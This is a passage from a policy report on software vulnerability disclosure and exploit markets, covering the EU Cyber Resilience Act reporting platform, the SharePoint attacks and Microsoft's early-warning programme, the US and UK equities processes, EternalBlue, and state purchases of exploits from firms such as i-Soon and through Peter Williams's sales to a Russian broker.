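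The October letter, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (R Street Institute, 2023), argued that governments might use the reports for spying, since the proposal did not forbid it and almost no member state had transparent oversight. The signatories also expected hackers to target the collected reports, because thieves had already stolen secret flaws from some of the best-protected organisations in the world. They said that leaving out the technical details would not solve this, since a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists can often work out the rest. They also worried that makers would become less willing to hear from researchers if each disclosure set off a round of government notifications.

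The signatories asked lawmakers to drop the duty or change it in four ways, and the final Act clearly makes one of those changes. It exempts flaws found through good-faith research, which largely answers the third worry. The reporting articles do not ban intelligence use or cite the international disclosure standard that the signatories wanted as a baseline. Lawmakers also rejected the request to delay reports until a patch was public, but they postponed the full description until after a fix and allowed national teams to delay sharing.

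In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify the reporting rules on the grounds that response teams need an overview of which flaws attackers are using, and that an exploited flaw in one country threatens the others because most products are sold across the whole EU. But the Commission later conceded part of the experts' case, accepting in its 2026 regulation that a report could, in rare cases, be enough to create an exploit without further research.

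The experts' fear of theft seems better founded than their fear of misuse by European governments. A reported flaw is of little use to a European intelligence service, because another attacker is already using it, the maker is probably working on a fix and users are being warned. A foreign service that broke into the platform would gain more, because it could learn of flaws that were still unpatched and might also discover that a maker had detected one of its own operations.

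Some reported flaws may never be fixed. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, makers must report attacks on products they no longer support, but their duty to repair flaws ends with the support period. An exploited flaw in an old router could stay useful to anyone who read the report for as long as people kept using the router.

### The first months

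ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. The first version had no automated way to submit reports, so companies had to type each one into a web form (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). ENISA's guide, updated on 15 October, describes other limitations. The platform is only in English, and its 72-hour counter starts at 48 hours when a company files the early warning, so it can mark a report as overdue too soon. A company's representative may file up to 20 reports before the national team has confirmed that the person works for the company. ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

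The guide does not include a count of the reports received, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many there are. ENISA must send its first report on trends to an EU cooperation group by September 2028. If hackers breach the platform, ENISA must tell the national teams and the Commission, but Article 16 does not require it to tell the public. The reporting duty will not apply to organisations that maintain free software, such as those behind React and Log4j, until December 2027.

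### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Attackers study a patch as soon as it comes out to learn what it fixes. To reduce that advantage, Microsoft gives security companies early warnings through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, whose members promise to keep the information secret. Until 2025, that information included some proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. Neither China's rule nor the European Act requires makers to hand over that much.

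Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese member of the programme, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw, according to Cyber Security News.

Microsoft told programme members about the SharePoint flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Trend Micro runs the Berlin contest where a researcher had demonstrated the flaw. The first known attempts to exploit it came on 7 July. The patch of 8 July only partly worked, so Microsoft issued an emergency fix on 20 July. By then hackers had reportedly broken into American federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

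In *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Microsoft blamed the attacks on two Chinese state groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third China-based group that was spreading ransomware. It was still investigating other groups. The attacks affected only customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers.

Childs suspects a leak partly because the attackers' exploit also got past the patch that came out the next day, as he told The Register in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*

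Members had known of the flaw for thirteen days when the attempts began. But staff at Microsoft and Trend Micro had known for longer, and the attackers could have found the flaw themselves. The patch was incomplete, so an exploit could have kept working after it even if its author did not know what the patch would change. The largest wave of attacks began around 18 July, ten days after the patch, when anyone could have studied it. Only the attempts on 7 July, the day before the patch, must have come from a leak or an independent discovery.

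In July 2025, after investigating whether a leak had occurred, Microsoft limited what it shares with members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members, including Chinese ones, now get a general written description without the exploit code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). The title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief by the Washington think tank FDD, overstates this change.

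Microsoft's limit made sense whether or not a member had leaked. China's rule does not clearly require a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's software, but the Alibaba case suggests that officials may expect it to. A member that supplied the intelligence service's database would also have had a quota to fill. Microsoft's wording, if read literally, now fits EU countries too, although the European rule requires the maker of the flawed product to report the flaw, not a security company that hears about it.

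Attacks on SharePoint continued after the restriction. In July 2026 attackers were exploiting a new zero-day in it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy from disclose.io.

### What makes a report useful to hackers

The risk probably depends most on who reads the reports. If China adopted the European trigger, its intelligence service would hear mainly about flaws that other hackers were already using and makers were about to fix. It would lose a good deal of useful information, but would still see any flaws that stayed unpatched. If European response teams received the reports that China requires, they would hold many flaws that no attacker knew about, and the lack of a ban on intelligence use would become a serious gap. A rule is most dangerous when it collects flaws before anyone has attacked them and also gives them to an organisation that hacks. China's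 rule collects flaws that early, and its list of partner organisations suggests that it also shares them with such an organisation.

The risk also depends on how long a fix takes, which neither rule fully controls. The European Act requires makers to repair flaws without delay, but a repair can be slow and incomplete, as SharePoint's was.

Defenders and attackers often want the same details. Working code helps a security company build a more reliable defence than a written description would, but it also helps an attacker build an exploit faster. Microsoft now gives some members of its early-warning programme less detail and accepts that their customers may be less well protected. Gold Eagle, a voluntary American clearinghouse for vulnerability findings that the White House announced in July 2026, will have to make the same choice about how much detail each participant sees.

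## How do the United States and Britain decide which flaws to keep secret?

The United States and Britain have each published the procedure that officials follow when an agency learns of a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. In both countries, officials are supposed to tell the maker unless they have an overriding national security reason to keep the flaw secret. Officials in both countries have said they disclose more than 90 percent of flaws, but neither government has released the numbers outsiders would need to check this. The American procedure does not cover several kinds of flaw, including some that agencies buy.

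Reporting laws play little part in this choice. It mostly concerns flaws that an agency's staff or contractors found, or that a seller or an ally supplied.

### Origins of the American process

Jason Healey and Michael Daniel recall in *After the Flood* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main hacking agency, sometimes found flaws so dangerous that its own staff wanted to tell the software's maker. In 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide what to do with the flaws it found. An "equity" is an agency's stake in what happens to a flaw.

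The process stayed secret until 2014, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter Zero Day. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, it revealed the process and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws.

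The ODNI did not mention that the agencies had ignored the process for its first three years. Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that it did not bring them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

A lawsuit forced the government to publish the first charter in 2016. In November 2017 the Trump administration issued a revised one, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Amy Gaudion, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, wrote in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) that this was still the latest public version in April 2024, but warned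 that officials might have replaced it with a classified one.

### A flaw's route through the 2017 charter

The charter covers flaws that are not publicly known and that the government learned of after 16 February 2010, though agencies may submit older ones. A flaw counts as publicly known once its maker is aware of it, even if no patch exists. By that definition, the SharePoint flaw would have fallen outside the process as soon as Microsoft learned of it in 2025, although it stayed usable for weeks afterwards.

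An agency that finds an eligible flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to alert the agencies on the Equities Review Board. An agency with a stake in the flaw then has five days to agree or object. If it objects, it meets the submitting agency and the secretariat to look for a compromise. If they cannot find one, they draw up options for the full board, which votes if it cannot reach consensus. Any agency with a stake can dispute the result within five days, in which case the National Security Council decides.

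The board includes both agencies that hack and agencies that defend. Zero Day, following the 2010 charter, lists the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State among the board's members. Nobody from outside government has a seat. Gaudion asks which agency would have represented Microsoft when the board considered a flaw in Windows, and the charter does not name one.

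If nobody objects, a software maker can learn of a flaw about two weeks after an agency submits it. That includes the seven business days the agency has to notify the maker, according to Zero Day. React's developers, by comparison, published a fix four days after the first report of a flaw. The delay does little harm if nobody else has found the flaw.

### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists the considerations in four groups. The defensive group is the longest, with sixteen items. Board members must ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely an adversary is to discover the flaw. They must also judge whether the maker would produce a working patch and whether owners would install it.

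Seven items concern the flaw's value for spying, military operations and criminal investigations, including whether the agency has another way to get the same result. One item concerns relations with industry, and another concerns relations with other countries.

Gaudion thinks the list leans towards keeping flaws secret. By a simple count, more of the questions favour disclosure, but some of the defensive ones can favour secrecy. For example, a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so the board must ask whether enough owners would install it to make up for that. If few would, the case for disclosure is weaker. The industry and foreign-relations questions concern the trouble the government would face if others learned that it had known about the flaw. None of the questions mentions privacy.

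The charter has no formula for combining the answers, and one might not help much. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the danger of its own flaws. Microsoft may know how many customers use a piece of code directly, but not how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. Board members have to make the same estimate with less information than the maker has.

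The board also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can give selected organisations advice on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, tell allied governments about it in confidence, or alert the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. An agency that learns that a malicious actor has the flaw must tell the secretariat at once, and the board must meet within one business day. The charter does not require the board to disclose the flaw at that meeting.

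### What never reaches the board

According to Zero Day, an agency does not have to put a flaw through the review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar agreement. A seller usually asks for such an agreement so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption for purchased flaws therefore covers some of the flaws that other buyers are most likely to hold, and keeping those flaws secret protects the public least.

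Gaudion lists further exceptions for "sensitive operations", for flaws that staff find while responding to an incident, and for mistakes in how a product is set up or used. The charter does not define a sensitive operation, and Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has pointed out that practically every offensive use of a flaw is sensitive. The last two exceptions look less worrying, but a classified annex contains more detail on all the exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell how broad any exception is.

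Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the chair of the board and tell the other members how many they have excluded, according to Zero Day. But Gaudion found that the charter has no penalty for failing to submit a flaw and no guidance on how to recognise one that qualifies.

### Thirty-nine flaws in fiscal 2023

The US government has published figures for one year, fiscal 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. It disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public through the process that year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The board was considering 29 of them for the first time and reconsidering the other ten from earlier years. The number that makers went on to patch is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

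The published figures don't show how many flaws the government keeps, because the ODNI reported only the number disclosed, not the number the board reviewed. The 29 disclosures could mean that the government kept about three flaws, if it disclosed 90 percent of new submissions, or 29, if it disclosed half.

The ten older flaws released in 2023 are weak evidence of how many the government keeps. If it kept three a year, ten would be more than three years' worth. Agencies may have submitted more flaws in earlier years, the government may have released unusually many in 2023, or it may keep more than 10 percent. Even if the 90 percent figure is accurate, it may mislead because it leaves out exempt flaws and counts all flaws equally. An agency could disclose dozens of minor flaws and keep the few that give access to the most valuable targets.

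The ODNI also did not explain why the board changed its mind about the ten flaws, or say how long the government had held them. Moussouris reasons that at each earlier review, the board must have decided that the danger had not grown enough to require disclosure. If the board released the flaws because other hackers had found them, that would be useful evidence of how often two parties discover the same flaw.

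The lack of information about patches also weakens the board's decisions. Its members must estimate how likely a maker is to fix a disclosed flaw and how many owners will install the fix. The intelligence agencies, which have the most interest in the outcome, do not keep a count that would show whether past estimates were right.

Congress gets more information than the public does. The law requires the ODNI to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified annual report with the number of flaws that agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed, so committee members should be able to calculate the share of reviewed flaws that were disclosed. Senator Ron Wyden's office told the newsletter Zero Day that this is still too little for proper oversight. An aide said that the public does not know how often the hacking agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions follow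 an appeal. The law also requires a public appendix for each year back to 2018, but when Zero Day reported in early 2025, the ODNI had released only the one for 2023.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, is the standard example of a kept secret that leaked. Gaudion writes that the NSA built it and that the government kept the flaw from Microsoft for about five years. In early 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool. Other hackers soon used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks that spread around the world that spring and summer and cost governments and companies billions of dollars. Investigators later blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia. The US government has never officially acknowledged making or using EternalBlue, but Microsoft and many journalists have concluded that it came from the NSA.

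Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, so both attacks hit computers whose owners had not installed it. Some of those owners might never have installed a patch, however early it came. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to update, and the attackers would have had to write their own exploit instead of using the leaked one.

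Nobody outside the government knows whether the equities board ever considered the flaw, which may have been exempt because an agency bought it or for another reason. If the government had held the flaw for five years by early 2017, it acquired it around 2012, when, by Daniel's account, only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found. The first decision to keep it may therefore have involved no defensive agency outside the NSA. Any later yearly reviews did not lead to disclosure in time to prevent the damage.

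The 2017 charter does require the board to consider whether hostile actors might "acquire knowledge" of a flaw as well as discover it, which covers theft. Officials find this risk hard to estimate because they have to judge how well their own agencies keep secrets. The EternalBlue leak is strong evidence that even a very capable agency can lose its tools, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since many other tools may never have leaked.

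### Britain's version

In November 2018, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. In the NCSC's announcement, *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, officials acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. The test is whether keeping a flaw secret has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers.

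A technical panel of specialists from across the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. GCHQ's Equity Board sits above the panel and is chaired by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. Cases the board cannot settle go to the NCSC's chief executive, who takes advice from an oversight committee and, Tech Monitor reported, also chairs it. Officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if they learn something new, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

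SecurityWeek judged the two countries' processes almost identical because only government agencies make the decisions in both. It noted that Britain involves only GCHQ and the NCSC, while the United States involves many agencies, though the British board can bring in other departments if needed. A more important difference is that the head of the defensive agency makes the final decision in Britain, while disputes in the United States go to the White House's security council. The British official still works within GCHQ, but the president's priorities are likely to count for more in the American process.

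Each process exempts flaws that the other country has shared. This is sensible between allies, because the agency that found a flaw should decide whether to disclose it. But it means that GCHQ could use a flaw the United States shared without considering whether a patch would make British users safer.

Outside oversight is the clearest advantage of the British system. The Commissioner first examined GCHQ's decisions voluntarily, at the invitation of its director, and regulations made this a legal duty on 8 December 2022. An independent official can therefore check whether GCHQ applies its own test. The public learns less, because IPCO gives no count of flaws kept or released. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) attributes the claim that Britain releases more than 90 percent of flaws to Robert Hannigan, a former GCHQ director. Like the American claim,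 this gives a percentage without a total, so it does not show how many flaws GCHQ keeps or how dangerous they are.

Few other governments have published anything similar. Gaudion lists Australia and Canada as having done so, and reported in 2024 that Germany, Japan and Lithuania were moving towards doing the same.

### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, who led the 2017 revision as White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended secrecy as a way to watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation. Known flaws and stolen passwords work least well against such actors. IPCO gives more routine uses, such as preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children.

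Police also want flaws so they can get around encryption. If investigators cannot read a suspect's messages in transit, they can hack the phone at either end. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Gaudion cites, argues that this is safer than forcing companies to build in special access for the police, which could introduce new weaknesses. That is a good argument against special access, but police can also hack phones through known flaws that suspects have not patched, so it justifies secrecy only where known flaws would not work.

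Another argument for secrecy is that a country that disclosed all its flaws would be disarming alone. If the United States did so, China and Russia would go on using theirs. No domestic or international law expressly forbids governments from keeping flaws secret. In 2015 a group of United Nations experts proposed a norm that states should encourage responsible reporting, but it is not binding. Disclosure also reduces the stock of rivals who have found the same flaw, because the flaw can then be patched. How much it does so depends on how often rivals find the same flaws, which a later section examines.

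British officials have also defended keeping the hackers and defenders close together. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, one official called it "naïve" to say that the NCSC should disclose everything. The official argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, and the defenders would be less likely to hear about them. This is a reason to give defenders a say over every flaw, but it does not show that GCHQ should keep any particular one secret.

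### The case against

Governments and their targets mostly use the same software. A flaw in Windows or a common router that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry also leaves American hospitals, banks, power companies and the frontier labs that hold AI model weights open to anyone else who finds it. An American agency could keep a flaw secret for use abroad while a Chinese group used the same flaw against an American lab, and neither the lab nor the product's maker would know to fix it.

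The danger is greater for a flaw in a common product than for one in, for example, a foreign-made radio that only one army uses. The charter's questions about how widely people use a product reflect this. EternalBlue worked against one of the most widely used products in the world, so a board that took those questions seriously would have needed an exceptional reason to keep the flaw secret for five years.

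Keeping flaws secret also makes it harder for governments to ask companies for help. In 2017, Brad Smith of Microsoft called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Gaudion notes that secrecy undercuts efforts to get industry to share information. This is a problem for voluntary schemes such as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, because a company may hesitate to volunteer a finding if it suspects the government is withholding similar ones.

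Some critics doubt that governments need secret flaws as much as they claim. David Kaye and Sarah McKune, whom Gaudion also cites, want governments to justify their claim that hacking tools are essential. Juliet Skingsley of Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that offensive operations deter opponents as well as people often claim. These doubts are reasonable but hard for outsiders to test, because the agencies keep both their successes and their failures secret.

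Keeping a small number of flaws secret seems justified, provided that somebody independent can see which ones are kept and why. The main weakness of the American system is that the agencies with the most to gain from a flaw choose which flaws to submit for review, take part in the decision, and face little scrutiny afterwards.

### Failed bills and a reporting duty

Members of Congress tried to put the process into law in May 2017, while companies were still recovering from WannaCry. Identical bills in the House and Senate, known as the PATCH Act, would have made the Department of Homeland Security chair the board and required every federal agency to submit flaws. They would also have sent reports to more congressional committees and given roles to an inspector general and the government's privacy oversight board. Neither bill left committee. Gaudion thinks the bills may have encouraged the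 White House to publish its new charter six months later.

After further attempts failed, Congress settled for requiring reports. The defence act for fiscal 2020 required the ODNI to name the official in each intelligence agency who decides which flaws to submit, and to describe how that official decides. It also requires the yearly figures. Because the law applies to intelligence agencies, it gives Congress less insight into other agencies that may use flaws.

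*To Patch or Not to Patch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, set out seven steps the Biden administration could take to make the process more transparent and accountable. Gaudion thinks Congress is badly placed to supervise such secret work and proposes that the inspector general of the intelligence community audit the whole stockpile instead. An inspector general has access to classified records and staff who can understand them, and would be the nearest American equivalent to Britain's Commissioner. An audit could also answer the questions about EternalBlue if the government released the findings.

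### If AI finds flaws in bulk

AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did when the US government designed its process for reviewing them. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in the online journal Lawfare that the expected surge in discoveries requires a new approach to the flaws that the United States keeps for hacking. Daniel oversaw the process at the White House, and Healey was a senior strategist at America's civilian cybersecurity agency.

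Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, suggested two months earlier that AI may return cybersecurity to a time when widespread flaws caused most incidents and stealthy, deceptive break-ins mattered less. His example was SQL Slammer, a worm that disrupted the internet in January 2003 and led the investment bank where he worked to disconnect for a week. If he is right, leaving a flaw in a common product unfixed becomes more dangerous, and the case for keeping it secret weakens.

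The current procedure would also struggle with the volume. The secretariat must notify the agencies about each flaw separately, each agency has five days to consider it, and every flaw the board keeps secret comes back for review a year later. Officials can probably manage this for a few dozen flaws. If agencies submitted 2,000 a year and the board kept 10 percent secret, it would have to reconsider 200 flaws the following year and up to 400 the year after that. Members would have little time for each one, and the agency that submitted a flaw would probably get its way more often.

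A flood of newly found flaws could push the board towards either secrecy or disclosure. Software makers with thousands of reports to handle will patch more slowly, which counts against disclosure under the charter's questions. But rivals with similar tools are more likely to find the same flaws, and an agency loses less by disclosing a flaw it can quickly replace. For widely used software, the case for disclosure seems stronger. The government could disclose flaws in such software automatically and leave the board to review unusual cases, though an agency might then exploit a flaw before reporting it.

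The security company Rapid7 also wants the government to update the process as part of a wider policy on flaws found by AI. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure needs to be coordinated nationally and internationally, and to include emergency responders.

However, Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could easily reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless someone gave a reason to disclose them. Only the reporting duty is law, so the White House could do this without a vote in Congress. It would have to notify the intelligence committees, but the public might not find out.

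## What do states buy on the exploit market?

States buy finished exploits, a year's access to everything a firm finds, skilled engineers' time, and complete spyware systems. Chinese agencies also buy data that contractors have already stolen. Sellers may promise that nobody else has the same exploit, but buyers have almost no way to check. In the best-documented breach of such a promise, a manager at an American supplier sold a Russian broker tools meant only for the United States and its allies.

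### Who sells and who buys

DeSombre Bernsen, whose study rests mainly on about thirty interviews, estimates that only the low hundreds of people worldwide consistently produce zero-day exploits. Some work alone and others in small specialist firms. Without government contacts they struggle to find a customer, so many sell to a broker. The broker may sell to another broker before the exploit reaches an agency, and each adds a margin. By then the agency may not know who found the flaw, and the researcher may not know how many governments have the exploit.

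Many of the large firms that sell hacking tools to the US government, such as L3Harris and RTX (formerly Raytheon), are defence contractors that also sell it weapons or other software. They can afford the audits and security clearances required for government contracts, and they subcontract much of the technical work to small firms. Foreigners generally can't hold an American clearance, but DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that foreign researchers may still end up supplying these contracts through middlemen, at extra cost to the government.

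Spyware companies sell a working system, which suits agencies with few hackers of their own. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, combines the exploits that break into a phone with the software that spies on its owner. Products like this have opened the market to many more governments. British intelligence has estimated that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services (cited in Panagiotopoulos 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*).

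### What a contract covers

The simplest contract is for one exploit. Before buying it, an American agency may have it tested to see how often it fails, because a failed attempt can leave traces on the target's device. The tester is sometimes a competitor of the seller, so the seller risks losing both the sale and the idea behind the exploit.

Some agencies instead pay a flat fee for a year's access to a firm's whole catalogue. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that certain customers did this to hide which exploit they wanted, though rising prices have probably made it rarer. Other customers refuse to say what they want, so a vendor may build an exploit that nobody intends to buy. Agencies also hire contractors' staff to work alongside their own researchers, and spyware companies guarantee to keep their product working for an agreed period.

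Buyers value exclusivity because each additional user makes defenders more likely to notice the exploit and have the flaw fixed. Some American agencies are so possessive that vendors avoid selling even unrelated products to other parts of the government. But exclusivity is very hard to enforce. If the same exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can say that another researcher found the flaw independently, which happens often enough to be believable. An attack on a modern phone also usually combines several exploits, so a set that looks exclusive may include one that a broker has sold to others.

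Payment often continues after delivery. The Russian broker in the case described below agreed to make an initial payment for each sale and periodic payments for support, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025). A buyer who pays in instalments loses less if the product's maker patches the flaw early. Instalments also give the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret, because a leak could end the payments.

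The exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements matters because sellers often want secrecy too. DeSombre Bernsen, unlike the newsletter Zero Day, writes that all flaws sold to the government go through the American equities process unless an agency obtains a waiver for a pressing national security need. The two accounts may refer to the same exception.

### How far to trust a price

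In early 2025, a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that it could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reached a government customer. These figures are one person's illustration of the mark-up, not an average from recorded sales.

Advertised prices can be much higher than the prices sellers agree to. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero, the Russian broker, has offered tens of millions of dollars for exploits against iPhones and Android phones. Peter Williams, the manager who sold to a Russian broker, agreed to sell eight components for up to $4 million, an average of at most $500,000 each. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million along with cryptocurrency and property, which suggests that he received less than the full amount.

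The advertisements could be genuine despite this gap, because the top offers are probably for a complete and reliable way into the newest phones, while Williams sold components. But a broker can advertise a huge sum at no cost, and the publicity attracts researchers, so advertised prices are best read as ceilings that few sales reach. The $35 million that Williams's employer reported losing measures the harm to the company, not the market price of what he sold.

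Prices have risen partly because phone and browser makers have made their products harder to attack. According to DeSombre Bernsen, an exploit took days or weeks to develop in the early 2000s and now often takes many months. A small firm selling exploits may depend on one or two sales a year, and one faulty exploit could bankrupt it. Even an exploit priced at several million dollars costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a wealthy state that wanted to steal one would probably worry less about the price than about finding a suitable exploit and trusting its seller.

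### What Google's 2025 count says about buying

Charrier and colleagues reported that commercial surveillance vendors were linked to more zero-days than state espionage groups in 2025. The vendors' total includes zero-days used by their customers, most of them presumably governments. Bought exploits therefore account for a large part of the zero-day attacks that investigators can see and attribute.

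Google's counting method probably exaggerates the vendors' lead. The vendors concentrate on phones and browsers. Several phone attacks in 2025 used three or more flaws, and Google counts each flaw separately. Researchers also recovered more complete sets of phone exploits than in earlier years. State groups concentrated on network-edge devices, where Google thinks it misses many attacks.

But the figures could also understate how much states buy. Google records who used a flaw, which may not be who found it. If a state group attacks with a contractor's exploit, Google still counts the attack under the state group. The figures don't separate the exploits governments buy from those they build, but they show that a government no longer needs its own research staff to use zero-days.

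The exploits on sale also affect which targets a buyer can reach. Spyware companies mostly sell access to phones, which would help a state watch a frontier lab's employees more than it would help reach the servers that hold the model weights. To reach those servers, a state would more likely need its own researchers or a specialist contractor.

### American and Chinese suppliers

DeSombre Bernsen finds that American agencies pay high prices for stealthy, reliable exploits but are slow to buy them. A senior Pentagon official called the American system "horrendously inefficient and broken". Chinese agencies accept a greater risk of detection in return for speed, and even city police bureaus can hire hacking firms directly. The Chinese government also holds prices down and pays its hackers poorly.

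Apple, Google and Microsoft spend heavily on fixing flaws that American agencies might want to use. Large Chinese companies such as Huawei, QiAnXin and Qihoo 360 instead provide services directly to China's military, and some fund smaller hacking firms. China also has more potential recruits. Its ten largest national hacking contests average more than 11,000 participants each, compared with about 2,000 at the leading contest backed by the US government.

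China also seems to get more use out of each exploit. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees described a system in which elite teams use a flaw first, and other groups receive it once outsiders discover it. Their main example is a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software that predates the Tianfu Cup flaw. A Chinese group was exploiting it two days before a researcher reported it to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. Several other Chinese groups began exploiting it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day.

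Outsiders have inferred this sharing from the timing, but some groups could have copied attacks they observed or bought the exploit from the same supplier. However the exploit spreads, defenders are in more danger after a Chinese team's use of it becomes known, because less careful groups may then use it against easier targets. DeSombre Bernsen wants US Cyber Command to use known flaws more often too, which would keep each purchased exploit useful for longer.

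Her evidence is stronger on the American side. The newsletter Risky Business, in *Comparing the American and Chinese 0day Pipelines*, called that half of the study excellent because of the people she interviewed, most of whom were from Five Eyes countries. Many of these interviewees buy or sell hacking tools and would benefit from the larger budgets she recommends. She discloses that her findings reflect her affiliations, and that one interviewee is her husband, who runs a Pentagon exploit research programme mentioned in the study.

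### The i-Soon files

More documentation exists for one Chinese company, i-Soon, a contractor in Chengdu whose marketing material and internal chat logs leaked online. DeSombre Bernsen dates the leak to 2023, but the analyses she cites appeared in February and March 2024.

The files show that i-Soon sold hacking on request, data it had already taken from victims, and software for choosing and tracking targets. Its former website listed more than fifty clients, including the Ministry of Public Security and many provincial and city police bureaus. Some bureaus that hired it were about the size of the Pittsburgh police. The firm also worked as a subcontractor for QiAnXin, and obtained flaws and tools from other companies when it couldn't produce them itself. One of its partners was Chengdu 404, which US prosecutors had linked to break-ins at more than 100 organisations and individuals.

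American contractors mostly sell tools for government hackers to use. A Chinese police bureau could instead pay i-Soon to do the hacking and deliver the results. The bureau would have little reason to care which flaw i-Soon used, and the flaw might never appear in any government record.

i-Soon was a small player. In January 2022, its co-founders compared it with Huawei and QiAnXin: "they've got 10,000 people, and we have a team of 100". The chat logs are good evidence of how such a firm finds work, since its staff didn't expect outsiders to read them. The marketing material is weaker evidence of what its products could do. Nor do the files say much about the best Chinese teams, because the government reportedly keeps its most sensitive operations in-house.

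### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at Trenchant, the division of L3Harris that develops hacking tools. From about 2022 to 2025, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which the company could sell only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency under several written contracts.

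Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). The judge said Williams had acknowledged harming the intelligence services of the United States and Australia.

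Williams's lawyers argued that the tools were not classified, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. They also said that as a manager he had access to all of Trenchant's products and sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm", as Zetter reported in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Outsiders can't test the claim about harm, because nobody has published a list of what he sold. SecurityWeek reports that Williams fired a Trenchant developer after blaming him for a separate leak.

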